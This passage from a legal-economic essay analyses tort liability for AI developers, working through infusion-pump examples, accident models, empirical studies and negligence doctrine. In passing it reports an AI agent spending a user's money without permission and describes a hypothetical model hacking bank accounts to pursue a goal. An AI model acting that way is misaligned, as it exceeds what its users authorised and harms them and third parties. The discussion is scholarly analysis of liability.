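Liability for speech often depends on what the speaker knew or intended, and an AI model has no intentions in the human sense. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes that courts presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and hold the people who design and use them to objective standards. The law sometimes requires proof of a guilty mind in speech cases because people might otherwise censor themselves,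 but Ayres and Balkin argue that software has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

Its developer may, however, and Tone warns that developers facing lawsuits will block useful subjects. That concern is much weaker when the system acts, because a developer that stops its model from setting dangerous infusion rates has removed nothing from public discussion.

### Whether a person really decided

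The fourth test depends mainly on whether someone exercised real judgment between the output and the harm. If a nurse reads a rate, sees that it is wrong and uses it anyway, she is the obvious person to sue. The developer can argue that her choice was a superseding cause, meaning a later act so independent that it ends earlier parties' responsibility. Carelessness that the developer could have foreseen usually does not end the developer's responsibility. Henderson notes that someone who deliberately bypasses a model's safeguards may also break the causal link.

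The Las Vegas crash shows how much the conditions of a person's decision matter. US Deadly Events' *Bonanza Air 114 approach crash (faulty chart) near Las Vegas, NV* reports that the Civil Aeronautics Board gave the probable cause as the captain's misinterpretation of the chart, but the judge in *Aetna* found the pilots without fault. Neither had used that chart before, and they had to read it by a red light, in the dark, during a blinding snowstorm over mountains. To show that the chart was legible, Jeppesen offered a film of a pilot reading it in a stationary trainer under strong television lights. The judge found this so far-fetched that he would have declared a mistrial if a jury had seen it. A developer's demonstration of its approval screen in a quiet office, to a nurse with one patient, might deserve a similar response.

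Human carelessness does not always defeat the claim either. In *Fluor*, the jury attributed all the negligence to the flight crew, who had apparently descended below the legal minimum altitude. The California Court of Appeal still sent the case back, because a manufacturer has to anticipate some misuse and the jury had not been instructed on strict liability.

A nurse's approval counts as real judgment only if she has enough time, a way to check the rate without relying on the model, and the practical freedom to refuse. Federal device law reflects a related idea by excluding some software whose recommendations a clinician can independently check.

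### Applying the tests to the pump and the valve

The four tests give similar answers when the model acts alone, and less consistent ones when a person is involved.

| Test | Model informs | Model proposes | Model acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the output a technical tool, like a chart? | Probably yes for a calculated infusion rate, no for a general explanation of a valve | Probably yes for both the drafted order and the valve setting | Probably yes |
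| Does the claim target what code does? | Usually no, unless the seller tells users to obey the output mechanically | Disputed, because approval may be only a click | Yes |
| Are the words part of a wrongful act? | Only if the model assists a specific wrong | Only if the model assists a specific wrong | The command is part of the act, but the patient must still show that the act was wrongful |
| Did a person exercise real judgment? | Often yes | Depends on how the person reviewed it | No, for this particular change |

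Suppose the model drafts 30 pump orders, one with the tenfold rate, and a nurse near the end of a night shift approves them all in two minutes, or four seconds each. Under the chart cases, the draft looks like a product despite the nurse's signature, just as the charts were products rather than books even though pilots chose to follow them. *Corley* suggests that the order keeps its functional side even though she had to click to approve it. *Vartuli* could support the opposite conclusion if the developer instructed nurses to review every order independently. The test for speech that is part of a wrong is almost no help, since nobody intended any harm. On causation, four seconds per order is poor evidence that the nurse exercised judgment, and the developer could easily have foreseen her haste.

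If a second nurse spends five minutes on the same order, compares it with the chart and wrongly concludes that the rate is right, the draft is probably still a product. The free-speech defence is stronger, because she read and understood the text before anything happened. The developer also has a better argument that it did not cause the harm, but that argument could fail because the draft may have misled her.

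Part of this disagreement disappears once a court separates three questions. The chart cases determine whether product liability is available. *Corley*, *Vartuli* and the rule on wrongful acts concern the constitutional defence, and human judgment matters mainly to causation. A patient suing a developer may have to win on all three, so no single distinction between text and action can decide the case.

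### The problem of nominal approval

If human approval protects developers from liability, they have a reason to add it whether or not it makes anyone safer. An approval button costs very little. A developer could sell a system that in practice runs infusion pumps, have a tired nurse click through its orders, and then argue that the system only made suggestions. The developer of a plant control system could likewise have an operator confirm a new valve setting every few minutes all night. Changing how much human involvement the law requires does not remove the problem, because developers can design for whatever the minimum is.

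The best reply is that courts need not treat the button as decisive. *Corley* gives them a reason to disregard a mere click, and under *Vartuli* they can consider how the seller expected people to use the product. But *Vartuli* relied heavily on marketing, and a developer can display "always verify" on every screen while advertising how many orders a nurse can clear in an hour. Ayres and Balkin offer a more robust principle. They argue that a warning should not excuse careless design, and that replacing a human agent with an AI should not reduce anyone's duty of care. The same reasoning would apply to an approval step that the developer knows people cannot perform properly.

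Courts would then need evidence of whether the review was real. Software can record the time spent on each order, which is useful evidence. The approval rate is less informative than it seems. If one draft in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, 200 drafts have about an 82% chance of containing no such error (0.999^200), so even a perfect reviewer would usually approve them all. A hospital could learn more by inserting test orders with known mistakes, blocked from reaching a pump, and counting how many the nurses caught.

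Careful nurses do prevent injuries. If liability rules ignore their approval altogether, a developer gets no credit for making careful review possible and has less reason to pay for a screen that shows the usual dose beside the proposed one. Asking whether each review was real, however, makes cases slower and less predictable, and the main advantage of a bright-line rule is that it avoids this.

If a signature moved only part of the damages to the hospital, it would still earn the developer some credit, but the developer would gain much less from adding a meaningless one. In *Fluor*, the court said that a jury could reduce the award to account for the crew's negligence, comparing their conduct with the defects in the chart. The trial judge in *Aetna* assigned 80% of the fault to Jeppesen and 20% to the airline, which had left its pilots to study new charts on their own. He reasoned that an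 airline's mistake endangers one plane at a time, while a bad chart endangers everyone who flies with it. His division of fault did not stand on appeal, so it carries little authority, but the comparison suits AI. A hasty signature endangers one patient, while a flaw in the model can produce the same wrong order in every hospital that uses it.

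## How liability rules change what a developer spends on safety

A developer decides how much to spend on safety months or years before a court assigns fault for an accident. A liability rule prevents injuries only if it changes that decision. Economists have a standard model of this effect, and much of the disagreement over negligence and strict liability for AI is about which of the model's assumptions fail for AI developers.

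### The accident model

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the model in a survey of a field that the author, an economist at Harvard Law School, helped to create. Let x be the amount a developer spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm that an accident causes. Care costs money but makes accidents less likely, so the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

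x + p(x)h,

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm.

Suppose a developer sells a hospital a model that controls infusion pumps, and an accident would cause $10 million of harm (an invented figure). The developer can take no care, basic care or thorough care.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1m | $1m |
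| Basic | $0.2m | 4% | $0.4m | $0.6m |
| Thorough | $0.5m | 0.5% | $0.05m | $0.55m |

Thorough care is best, but only slightly, because it costs $300,000 more than basic care and prevents another $350,000 of expected harm. It leaves a 0.5% risk, but under the model the developer shouldn't spend another $100,000 to remove it, because the remaining expected harm is only $50,000.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm the system causes. Its expected costs are therefore the totals in the last column, and it chooses thorough care because that costs it the least.

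A negligence rule leads to the same choice for a different reason. Suppose the court defines reasonable care as thorough care. A developer that does less has to pay for its precautions and any accident, which costs it $1 million with no care or $600,000 with basic care. Thorough care costs $500,000, and a developer that takes it owes nothing if an accident happens. The developer therefore chooses thorough care, and patients bear the remaining $50,000 of expected harm.

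Shavell credits this result to a 1973 paper by Brown. If courts always judged care correctly and developers always paid what they owed, the choice between the two rules would not affect how carefully developers built each system. The next table shows how the developer's expected costs change when those conditions fail.

| Situation | No care | Basic care | Thorough care | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
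| Strict liability | $1m | $0.6m | $0.55m | Thorough |
| Negligence, judged accurately | $1m | $0.6m | $0.5m | Thorough |
| Negligence, court can verify only basic care | $1m | $0.2m | $0.5m | Basic |
| Strict liability, developer has $2m | $0.2m | $0.28m | $0.51m | None |
| Negligence, judged accurately, developer has $2m | $0.2m | $0.28m | $0.5m | None |
| Strict liability, victims claim for half of harms | $0.5m | $0.4m | $0.525m | Basic |
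| The same, with doubled damages | $1m | $0.6m | $0.55m | Thorough |

### Care that a court cannot verify

A court can require only precautions it can check. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror, which nobody can establish after a crash. For the pump, basic care might mean running a standard set of tests and filing the results. Thorough care might also include months of searching for rare failures, such as a faulty sensor combined with an unusual drug concentration. A court can check the test results, but it can't easily tell how hard the engineers searched.

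If the legal standard requires only basic care, the developer spends $200,000 and owes nothing. Thorough care would cost it another $300,000 and bring it no legal benefit, even though patients would be $350,000 better off. Strict liability avoids this problem because the court only has to establish the harm and its cause, not judge the developer's care.

How much this matters for AI depends on how much of a developer's work outsiders can reconstruct. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a long defence of negligence, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan notes that plaintiffs can already make detailed allegations. The complaint over the teenager Adam Raine's suicide, for example, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Internal records can prove that kind of shortcut, but they are less useful for proving that a developer should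 have thought of a test nobody on its staff proposed.

Courts can also make the opposite mistake and find a careful developer negligent. Shavell explains that a company facing this risk may take more care than is worthwhile, because a wide margin of safety protects it if a court underestimates how careful it was. Doctors do this when they order unnecessary tests to avoid blame, a practice called defensive medicine. A pump developer could similarly make its model stop and call a nurse at the slightest irregularity, which would protect the developer but waste the nurse's time.

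The model also assumes that the developer knows p(x). In practice the developer has to run tests to find out, and Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits can discourage it from doing so. A developer that discovers its AI system sometimes confuses two drug concentrations can fix the fault, but a plaintiff may use the record of that discovery to show that the developer knew of the danger. Under strict liability, the plaintiff no longer needs the record to win, but could still use it to persuade a jury to award more money.

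### Developers that cannot pay

A $10 million judgment deters a company less if the company has only $2 million. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay the full damages it would owe. If it can pay only y, it chooses its safety spending x to minimise x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm an accident would cause.

With $2 million at stake, a developer that takes no care expects to pay $200,000 in damages. Basic care would cost $200,000 and lower expected damages to $80,000, for a total of $280,000, so the developer takes no care. A negligence rule does not change this, because the developer would have to spend $500,000 on precautions to avoid an expected $200,000 in damages.

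Negligence does work better for a company that can pay most but not all of the damages. Suppose the developer has $8 million. Under strict liability, basic care costs it $520,000 and thorough care $540,000, so it chooses basic care. Under accurate negligence, thorough care ends the developer's liability and so costs only $500,000, and the developer chooses it. With these figures, strict liability produces thorough care only if the developer has more than about $8.6 million, while negligence does so above $7.5 million.

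Ramakrishnan argues for negligence rather than strict liability in cases of catastrophic harm, which could bankrupt even the largest AI companies. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cost $1 trillion under the safer release and $5 trillion under the more profitable one. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the safer release, since either disaster would take everything it has. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had acted reasonably. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can then argue internally for more precautions, because precautions offer some protection from bankruptcy.

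This advantage has limits, as working through another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows. A developer with $5 billion faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of harm. It can reduce the risk to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million or to 0.1% for $200 million. The most expensive option is clearly best for society, but the cheapest has an expected cost to the developer of only $60 million, which is $10 million for safety plus $50 million for the 1% chance of losing its $5 billion. The developer would spend $50 million to avoid being found negligent, but not $200 million. If courts required the most expensive option, it would therefore choose the cheapest one and accept the risk of liability.

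Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on how much harm an accident causes as well as how much the company can pay. A large AI company could pay for an injury from an infusion pump. A start-up that builds a plant controller on top of another company's model might not be able to pay for a toxic release. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) warns that the failure of an AI system running critical infrastructure could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, possibly more than insurers can cover. People who misuse AI may have even less to lose, and the paper gives the example of terrorists, whom a damages award is unlikely to deter.

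Small companies also have little reason to insure themselves fully. A company with $2 million in assets that bought $10 million of cover would spend most of the premium on losses it would never have to pay. This is one argument for making insurance compulsory.

### Harms that nobody claims for

A developer can also avoid paying when nobody sues. A patient who receives too much of a drug may blame the illness, or may never learn that software controlled the pump. Other losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. Suing over that amount would not be worthwhile, but the same fault repeated across a million users would cost them more than $31 million. Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or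 more to run for every dollar victims receive.

If victims claim for only half of the pump accidents, a developer under strict liability treats a $10 million harm as a $5 million one. Its expected cost is then $400,000 with basic care and $525,000 with thorough care, so it chooses basic care. An accurate negligence rule also fails to induce thorough care, which would cost the developer $500,000, compared with an expected $400,000 for basic care.

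If a developer pays for only a fraction q of the harm it causes, the standard remedy is for the court to multiply each award by 1/q. When q is one half, the court doubles the award to $20 million. The developer's expected payment per accident then returns to $10 million, and thorough care is again the cheapest choice. Some proposals for punitive damages against AI developers are based on this theory.

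The formula is hard to apply because nobody counts the accidents that victims miss. Suppose a court doubles the damages when victims already claim for every accident. The developer still takes thorough care, but its total cost rises from $550,000 to $600,000, so it might withdraw a system worth $580,000 that should stay on the market. Multiplying damages also doesn't help when a company can't pay the extra amount. If the developer has only $10 million, doubling a $10 million award doesn't increase what it pays.

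Now suppose strict liability always splits the damages equally between the developer and the hospital. The developer again expects to pay $5 million per accident, so it again stops at basic care. Shavell shows that a negligence rule, accurately applied, works better when several parties contribute to a risk and act separately. If the hospital has taken due care, a careless developer owes the full $10 million. The two companies could also solve the problem by contract. Moving from basic to thorough care would save the hospital $175,000 in expected damages and raise the developer's total expected costs by $125,000, so both would gain if the hospital paid the developer, say, $150,000 to make the change.

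### Whether to release a system at all

Liability affects both how widely a company uses a risky technology and how careful it is each time. Economists call these the level of activity and the level of care. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared how strict liability and negligence affect each, and the distinction has been central to the field since.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the shop because the view is slightly nicer. The extra distance puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any court would call the choice negligent if the driver drove well. Under strict liability, the driver would have to weigh the view against the expected cost of hitting someone.

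For the pump, activity means whether the developer releases the system and how many hospitals install it. Suppose the system is worth $520,000, including its value to patients, and the developer can collect all of that from the hospital. Even with thorough care, which costs $500,000, the system would cause $50,000 in expected injuries. The total cost of $550,000 exceeds the system's value, so nobody should install it. Under negligence, the developer pays only for the care and makes $20,000 by selling the system, while patients bear the cost of the injuries. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the injuries too and lose $30,000, so it would keep the system off the market.

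Under negligence, the price of a system may not include the expected harm to people who didn't buy it, such as patients, so hospitals install too many systems. If 1,000 hospitals install this system, patients bear $50 million of expected harm even though every installation meets the legal standard.

Strict liability can instead keep a worthwhile system off the market when it benefits people who don't pay for it. Suppose a pump model is worth $540,000 to its developer but $2 million to society, because other companies can build on its design and patients get safer treatment. Under strict liability, the model would cost the developer $550,000 and earn $540,000, so the developer would withhold it and society would lose a net benefit of $1.45 million. Under negligence, the developer would spend $500,000 and release it.

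Shavell (2018) answers in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that governments should combine strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit others. In this example, a subsidy of only a little more than $10,000 would change the developer's mind. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could subsidise AI so precisely. A general grant might persuade a company to release a model, but the company would still have a reason to block any answer or action that could lead to a claim. To offset this incentive, the government would need to know which of the model's uses were worth encouraging.

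The objection is convincing for general-purpose models, the case Ramakrishnan intends it for. It is weaker for a system that only runs infusion pumps or plant valves, because the customer pays for much of the benefit and people outside the sale are mainly exposed to the risk. The steam a plant saves can be valued, and the nursing time a hospital saves can be measured.

Scholars also disagree about how far negligence ignores activity. According to Ramakrishnan, Gabriel Weil has argued that negligence cannot cover harm from AI behaviour that no known precaution would have prevented, because a plaintiff could not name anything the developer should have done differently. Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have kept the model off the market, and that a court can treat a reckless release as a lack of care. Pennsylvania's highest court, for instance, has said that a drug company breaches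 its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

That reply works for a system that is obviously too dangerous, but less well for the pump system worth $520,000, where a court would have to value every benefit and find that the costs exceeded the total by $30,000. A court is even less likely to decide that a safe enough system should be in 600 hospitals instead of 1,000. A negligence rule can therefore prevent some bad releases, but it gives a developer little reason to limit a product whose costs only slightly exceed its benefits.

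### Evidence from car insurance

The model predicts that people take less care when they have to pay for less of the harm they cause. Researchers have tested this by studying what happened when US states changed their liability laws, and some of the longest records are about cars.

By 1975, 16 states had adopted no-fault car insurance, under which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of who caused the crash, and the law limits lawsuits against the other driver. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) studied deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. States that limited lawsuits usually also made insurance compulsory, and earlier studies had not separated the two changes, so they compared no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance. After controlling for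 lasting differences between states and national changes from year to year, they estimated that limiting lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6%.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions. An early study found that no-fault laws increased deaths. A second team repeated the analysis with more years of data and found the opposite, and others found no significant effect. A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship, concluded that the evidence on drivers was mixed after nearly a dozen such studies.

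Cohen and Dehejia also estimated the effect of insurance itself, which can make drivers less careful because someone else pays for the damage. They found that when the share of uninsured drivers fell by one percentage point, deaths rose by about 2%. That seems too large, because if the newly insured drivers had previously been involved in 1% of deaths, their involvement would have had to triple. Drivers without insurance may be more dangerous than average, which would make the estimate more plausible, but the simpler comparison of states before and after they made insurance compulsory showed no clear change in deaths.

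The direction of the 6% result is more useful for AI than its size. Drivers have a strong reason to avoid crashes under any liability rule, because they could die in one. If liability affects even people who are risking their own lives, it should matter more to a company that puts only strangers at risk. Companies are also more likely than drivers to compare the cost of a precaution with the damages they expect to pay. But a developer may care about its reputation whatever the law says, and the traffic data don't measure how much.

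### Evidence from medical malpractice

Malpractice law is closer to the pump example because it concerns injuries in hospitals. Many states have capped non-economic damages, which compensate patients for pain and suffering. If liability makes doctors careful, these caps should make hospitals somewhat more dangerous.

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable adverse events in hospitals became more common after states capped malpractice damages. The study compared changes in hospitals in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, with changes in other states. It measured safety with a set of official indicators of adverse events, according to an abstract of the earlier working paper, posted by the consumer group Public Citizen.

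Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found that damage caps had at most a modest effect on deaths in hospital, avoidable admissions, cancer screening and injuries to mothers during childbirth. They used national hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. Changing the standard of care mattered more. Where states began to demand more of doctors, injuries to mothers and preventable complications fell in areas that had provided worse care, but did not detectably change in areas that were already doing well.

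The accident model can explain the difference. Doctors who follow common practice are usually not negligent, so changing the size of awards gives them little reason to change what they do, but changing what counts as adequate care does give them a reason.

*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on non-economic damages generally reduce health spending without making patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals benefit from caps. A bigger problem, which Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge, is that many studies found no clear effect, possibly because their estimates were too imprecise to detect one. The review also includes some evidence of harm. Besides Zabinski and Black's result, one study found more deaths from medical and surgical complications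 after caps took effect.

The finding hardest to reconcile with the deterrence theory comes from military hospitals, where active-duty patients cannot sue their doctors for malpractice. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that this immunity led to fewer diagnostic procedures and lower inpatient spending, but had no detectable effect on various birth outcomes. Military doctors presumably still have other reasons to be careful, including superiors, professional pride and other patients who can sue. Even so, if lawsuits were the main reason doctors avoid mistakes, removing the threat of them should have made outcomes visibly worse.

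Another group of reforms supports the idea that it matters who pays. Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the whole award from any one of several defendants, even one that was only slightly at fault. Many states have limited this rule. Of the nine results on obstetric care that Courtemanche and Garuccio count, six showed better outcomes after the limits and none showed worse ones. This may be because careless doctors could no longer leave a richer defendant to pay for their mistakes. If so, a rule that made the hospital pay for all the harm caused by a faulty pump model could make the model's developer less careful.

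Doctors' weak response to damage caps is poor evidence that AI developers would respond weakly too. Most doctors have malpractice insurance, and an individual doctor's decisions affect relatively few patients. A developer's single decision about testing affects every hospital that buys its system. If thorough care prevents $350,000 of expected harm at each of 1,000 hospitals, skipping it exposes the developer to another $350 million in expected damages under strict liability, which its managers are unlikely to overlook. The finding about standards probably applies better to AI developers. They have no long-established custom for testing systems that control pumps, and if courts accept whatever most developers do, larger awards may not improve that testing.

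### Evidence from medical implants

Studies of drivers and doctors mostly measure how carefully people act. Ramakrishnan uses vaccines to illustrate the concern that liability keeps useful products off the market, since manufacturers probably underproduced or withdrew them partly because of lawsuits. Galasso and Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) tests this concern more directly, using medical implants.

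Around 1990, the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in it. DuPont won nearly all of these cases, but after years of expensive litigation. Large lawsuits over silicone breast implants also worried suppliers, and several stopped selling materials to implant makers. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patenting fell by about a third relative to the other devices, while the suppliers' patenting in polymers did not change significantly. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from such suits.

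The suppliers were in much the same position as the developer whose model is worth $540,000 to it and $2 million to everyone else. They earned very little from each implant but could be sued over the whole injury, so they left. The result does not show that patients were worse off, since a patent count includes bad implants as well as good ones, and some of the missing products might have injured people.

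A company that sells access to a general-purpose AI model could react as the suppliers did. If a pump manufacturer pays it a few cents per patient, one $10 million claim could exceed years of income from that customer, and the company could forbid medical use. A developer that sells only pump-control systems cannot leave the market as easily, and has more reason to spend money on making its system safer. Strict liability is therefore more likely to improve safety when it falls on the company that builds and sells the system that takes actions than when it falls on all of that company's suppliers.

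## Negligence and the question of what reasonable care requires

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, as Ramakrishnan points out, since courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. A negligence claim requires the injured person to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a model raises an infusion pump to ten times the correct rate without anyone's approval, and the patient survives with brain damage. His claim against the developer will fail if he does not prove every one of these elements.

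### Where the patient's claim can fail

Duty is the easiest step here. A judge decides it, and the general duty of reasonable care clearly covers a patient on the pump. Judges sometimes rule that a category of defendants owes no duty because liability would do too much harm elsewhere. Car dealers, for example, need not check that their customers have valid driving licences. The developer of a general-purpose model might ask for a similar exemption if another company had adapted the model to run pumps, but the company that sold the finished pump system could hardly do so.

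Breach causes more trouble. The patient has to identify something that a reasonably careful developer would have done and this one did not. Lawyers often express the comparison in a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < PL,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. In the earlier pump example, thorough care cost $300,000 more than basic care and prevented $350,000 of expected harm, so a developer that stopped at basic care was negligent. Leaving the last 0.5% risk in place was not negligent, because removing it would have cost more than it saved.

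Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger to third parties. Under negligence, a patient injured by the remaining risk gets nothing, however badly he is hurt. The rule deters careless developers, but it was never meant to compensate everyone who is injured.

Foreseeability matters to both duty and causation. An overdose is the most obvious danger of an infusion pump, so the developer would struggle to call this injury unforeseeable, even if nobody had thought of the particular fault. Foreseeability is harder to judge for general-purpose agents. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user tells a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts. They think the developer may be liable, because it could arguably have foreseen this kind of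 misbehaviour. But they warn that foreseeability is pliable, and that judges sometimes use it to reject liability they consider unfair.

Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer answered a claim over its model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented that behaviour. In the suit over Adam Raine's suicide, for instance, OpenAI argued that it had tested the model thoroughly.

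To establish causation, the patient must prove both that the model set the dangerous rate and that the overdose would not have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care. He may be able to prove the first from the pump's log. The second is harder. If the developer skipped a test that had a 40% chance of revealing the fault, the overdose would probably have happened even with the test, so the patient loses on the balance of probabilities. Gabriel Weil argues that the second requirement will often defeat claims over AI, because models are too opaque for anyone to trace how more testing would have changed their behaviour.

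Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), which also concerned a drug overdose, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The defendant had to pay full damages even though a search could easily have failed.

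Herbosch compares the problem to medical malpractice, where it can also be uncertain whether better treatment would have helped the patient, and argues that courts can extend the solutions they use there. Under Calabresi's approach, the pump patient would have a good chance of getting his case to a jury despite the 40% figure. But a judge may decline to follow it, and the patient will have to accept a lower settlement because of that risk.

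The last step, damage, is simple for this patient because brain damage is a bodily injury. It is a much bigger obstacle for people who lose only money or suffer only emotional harm.

### Evidence of reasonable care

Juries get little guidance on breach. Under California's standard instruction, they must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, and the lawyers have to supply any more specific guidance.

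Courts deciding what reasonable care requires usually start with what other companies do. They treat a failure to follow safety standards and industry customs as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. If a pump controller harms a patient, and its maker did not put a fixed ceiling on the rate when other makers did, the patient has a good argument that the maker was negligent.

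Breaking a safety statute can be even stronger evidence of negligence, and sometimes conclusive, but only if the statute is meant to prevent the sort of harm that occurred. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to have safety protocols against catastrophic harm, including serious crimes that a model might commit without human oversight. Violating those laws could badly damage a developer's defence if its AI system attacked a hospital network, but would do little to help a single patient suing over an overdose. Unless a legislature has said otherwise, courts usually treat regulatory compliance as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care.

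A developer's own documents may be the best evidence of whether it took reasonable care. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California court relied on Ford's internal cost-benefit analyses to show that the company knew about the risks of the Pinto's fuel system. AI developers also keep test results and incident reports, and many publish safety policies that promise particular checks before release. Such a promise doesn't set the legal standard, but a jury will want to know why a developer skipped a check it had publicly promised. A careful developer can use the same records to defend itself by showing that it looked for faults and fixed them.

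Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, extend this approach to the AI system itself. They propose that courts examine three of its characteristics as evidence about the people responsible for it:

- The goal that the system pursues is evidence of their purpose.
- Its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what they could have foreseen.
- Its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

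For the pump, a court could ask whether training rewarded the model for keeping blood pressure on target without penalising extreme doses. It could check whether the log recorded a warning or a low confidence score just before the rate changed, and whether anything prevented the model from exceeding the usual maximum.

Mukherjee and Chang cite an October 2023 accident in which a driverless Cruise car dragged a trapped pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. Its sensors had tracked the person, but the software misclassified the impact and carried out its default manoeuvre. Engineers, rather than a driver, had decided in advance when the car should pull over, and a court can assess whether that decision was reasonable.

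The proposal works well when a system has recorded a warning that its developer ignored. Mukherjee and Chang are less convincing when they suggest that developers should also answer for the knowledge in a model's training data. A large language model's training text covers maximum doses and almost every other known hazard, so hardly any accident would count as unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang leave the limits to the courts. Relying on recorded risk scores also gives developers a reason not to record them, unless courts treat the lack of a record as a failing in itself.

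### Ordinary care or professional care

Courts also need to decide whose care to use as the benchmark. Ayres and Balkin, who favour objective standards for everyone involved, would expect the designers of models that defame people to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test thoroughly, and keep updating the models as new problems appear. These precautions all have obvious counterparts for a pump.

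The hospital would have its own duty not to use a badly trained or regulated system, much as an employer must train and supervise staff. Fiduciaries, who must put a client's interests first, would still owe their usual higher standard of care when using AI.

Other scholars want to treat AI development as a profession. Ramakrishnan notes that Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi have each suggested a professional standard modelled on medical malpractice. Mukherjee and Chang similarly propose that courts compare a defendant with a prudent expert who understands how such models fail. Part of that expert's job would be red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.

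An expert benchmark suits work that few jurors could judge by common sense. The malpractice model's serious drawback is that it defers to custom, and developers have no settled custom yet for testing systems that run pumps. Mukherjee and Chang's version partly avoids this problem because it also measures developers against published guidance, such as the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Until good customs exist, courts would do better to demand expert knowledge from developers without deferring to industry practice.

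### Proving fault in an opaque system

Many scholars doubt that victims can prove negligence when nobody can explain why a model acted as it did. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, writing about self-driving cars, predicted that arguments over blame would become expensive disputes about obscure engineering failures. Mukherjee and Chang also think that a system's autonomy can protect everyone involved from liability, because the user gave a harmless instruction and the developer supplied a general-purpose tool.

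Ramakrishnan replies that a negligence case is about the company's conduct, which is much easier to understand than the model. In suits over ordinary cars, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the fatality rate. When courts decide whether an employer was careless in hiring or training someone, they don't need to know how that person's brain works. The pump patient could ask which tests the developer ran, how often other hospitals had reported overdoses and who approved the release, without explaining why the model set that rate.

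This answer is persuasive for obvious carelessness, such as releasing a pump model after a few days of testing. It helps less when the developer did a fair amount of testing. If the developer ran 5,000 simulated cases, the jury needs an expert to say whether that was enough, and Ramakrishnan accepts that such experts may be hard to find. Much of the relevant knowledge is inside the AI companies. Leading independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, employ former employees of those companies and depend on the companies for access to models. An expert who wants to keep that access, or who still owns shares in a former employer, may not want to testify against a developer.

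### What negligence covers that other rules miss

Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence is that it covers more cases than product liability, which applies only when a company sells or otherwise distributes a product commercially. Developers can cause serious harm without doing either.

If a thief steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and uses the model to kill people, the developer may have been negligent in guarding the weights even though it sold nothing. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court recognised a similar duty to guard anthrax against theft and criminal misuse. Weights can also go missing in transit to a customer or tester. OpenAI staff have carried a model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed guards.

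A developer might also publish a model's weights with no commercial motive. If the model then leads a teenager to self-harm because the developer failed to test it, product liability almost certainly does not apply, but negligence does.

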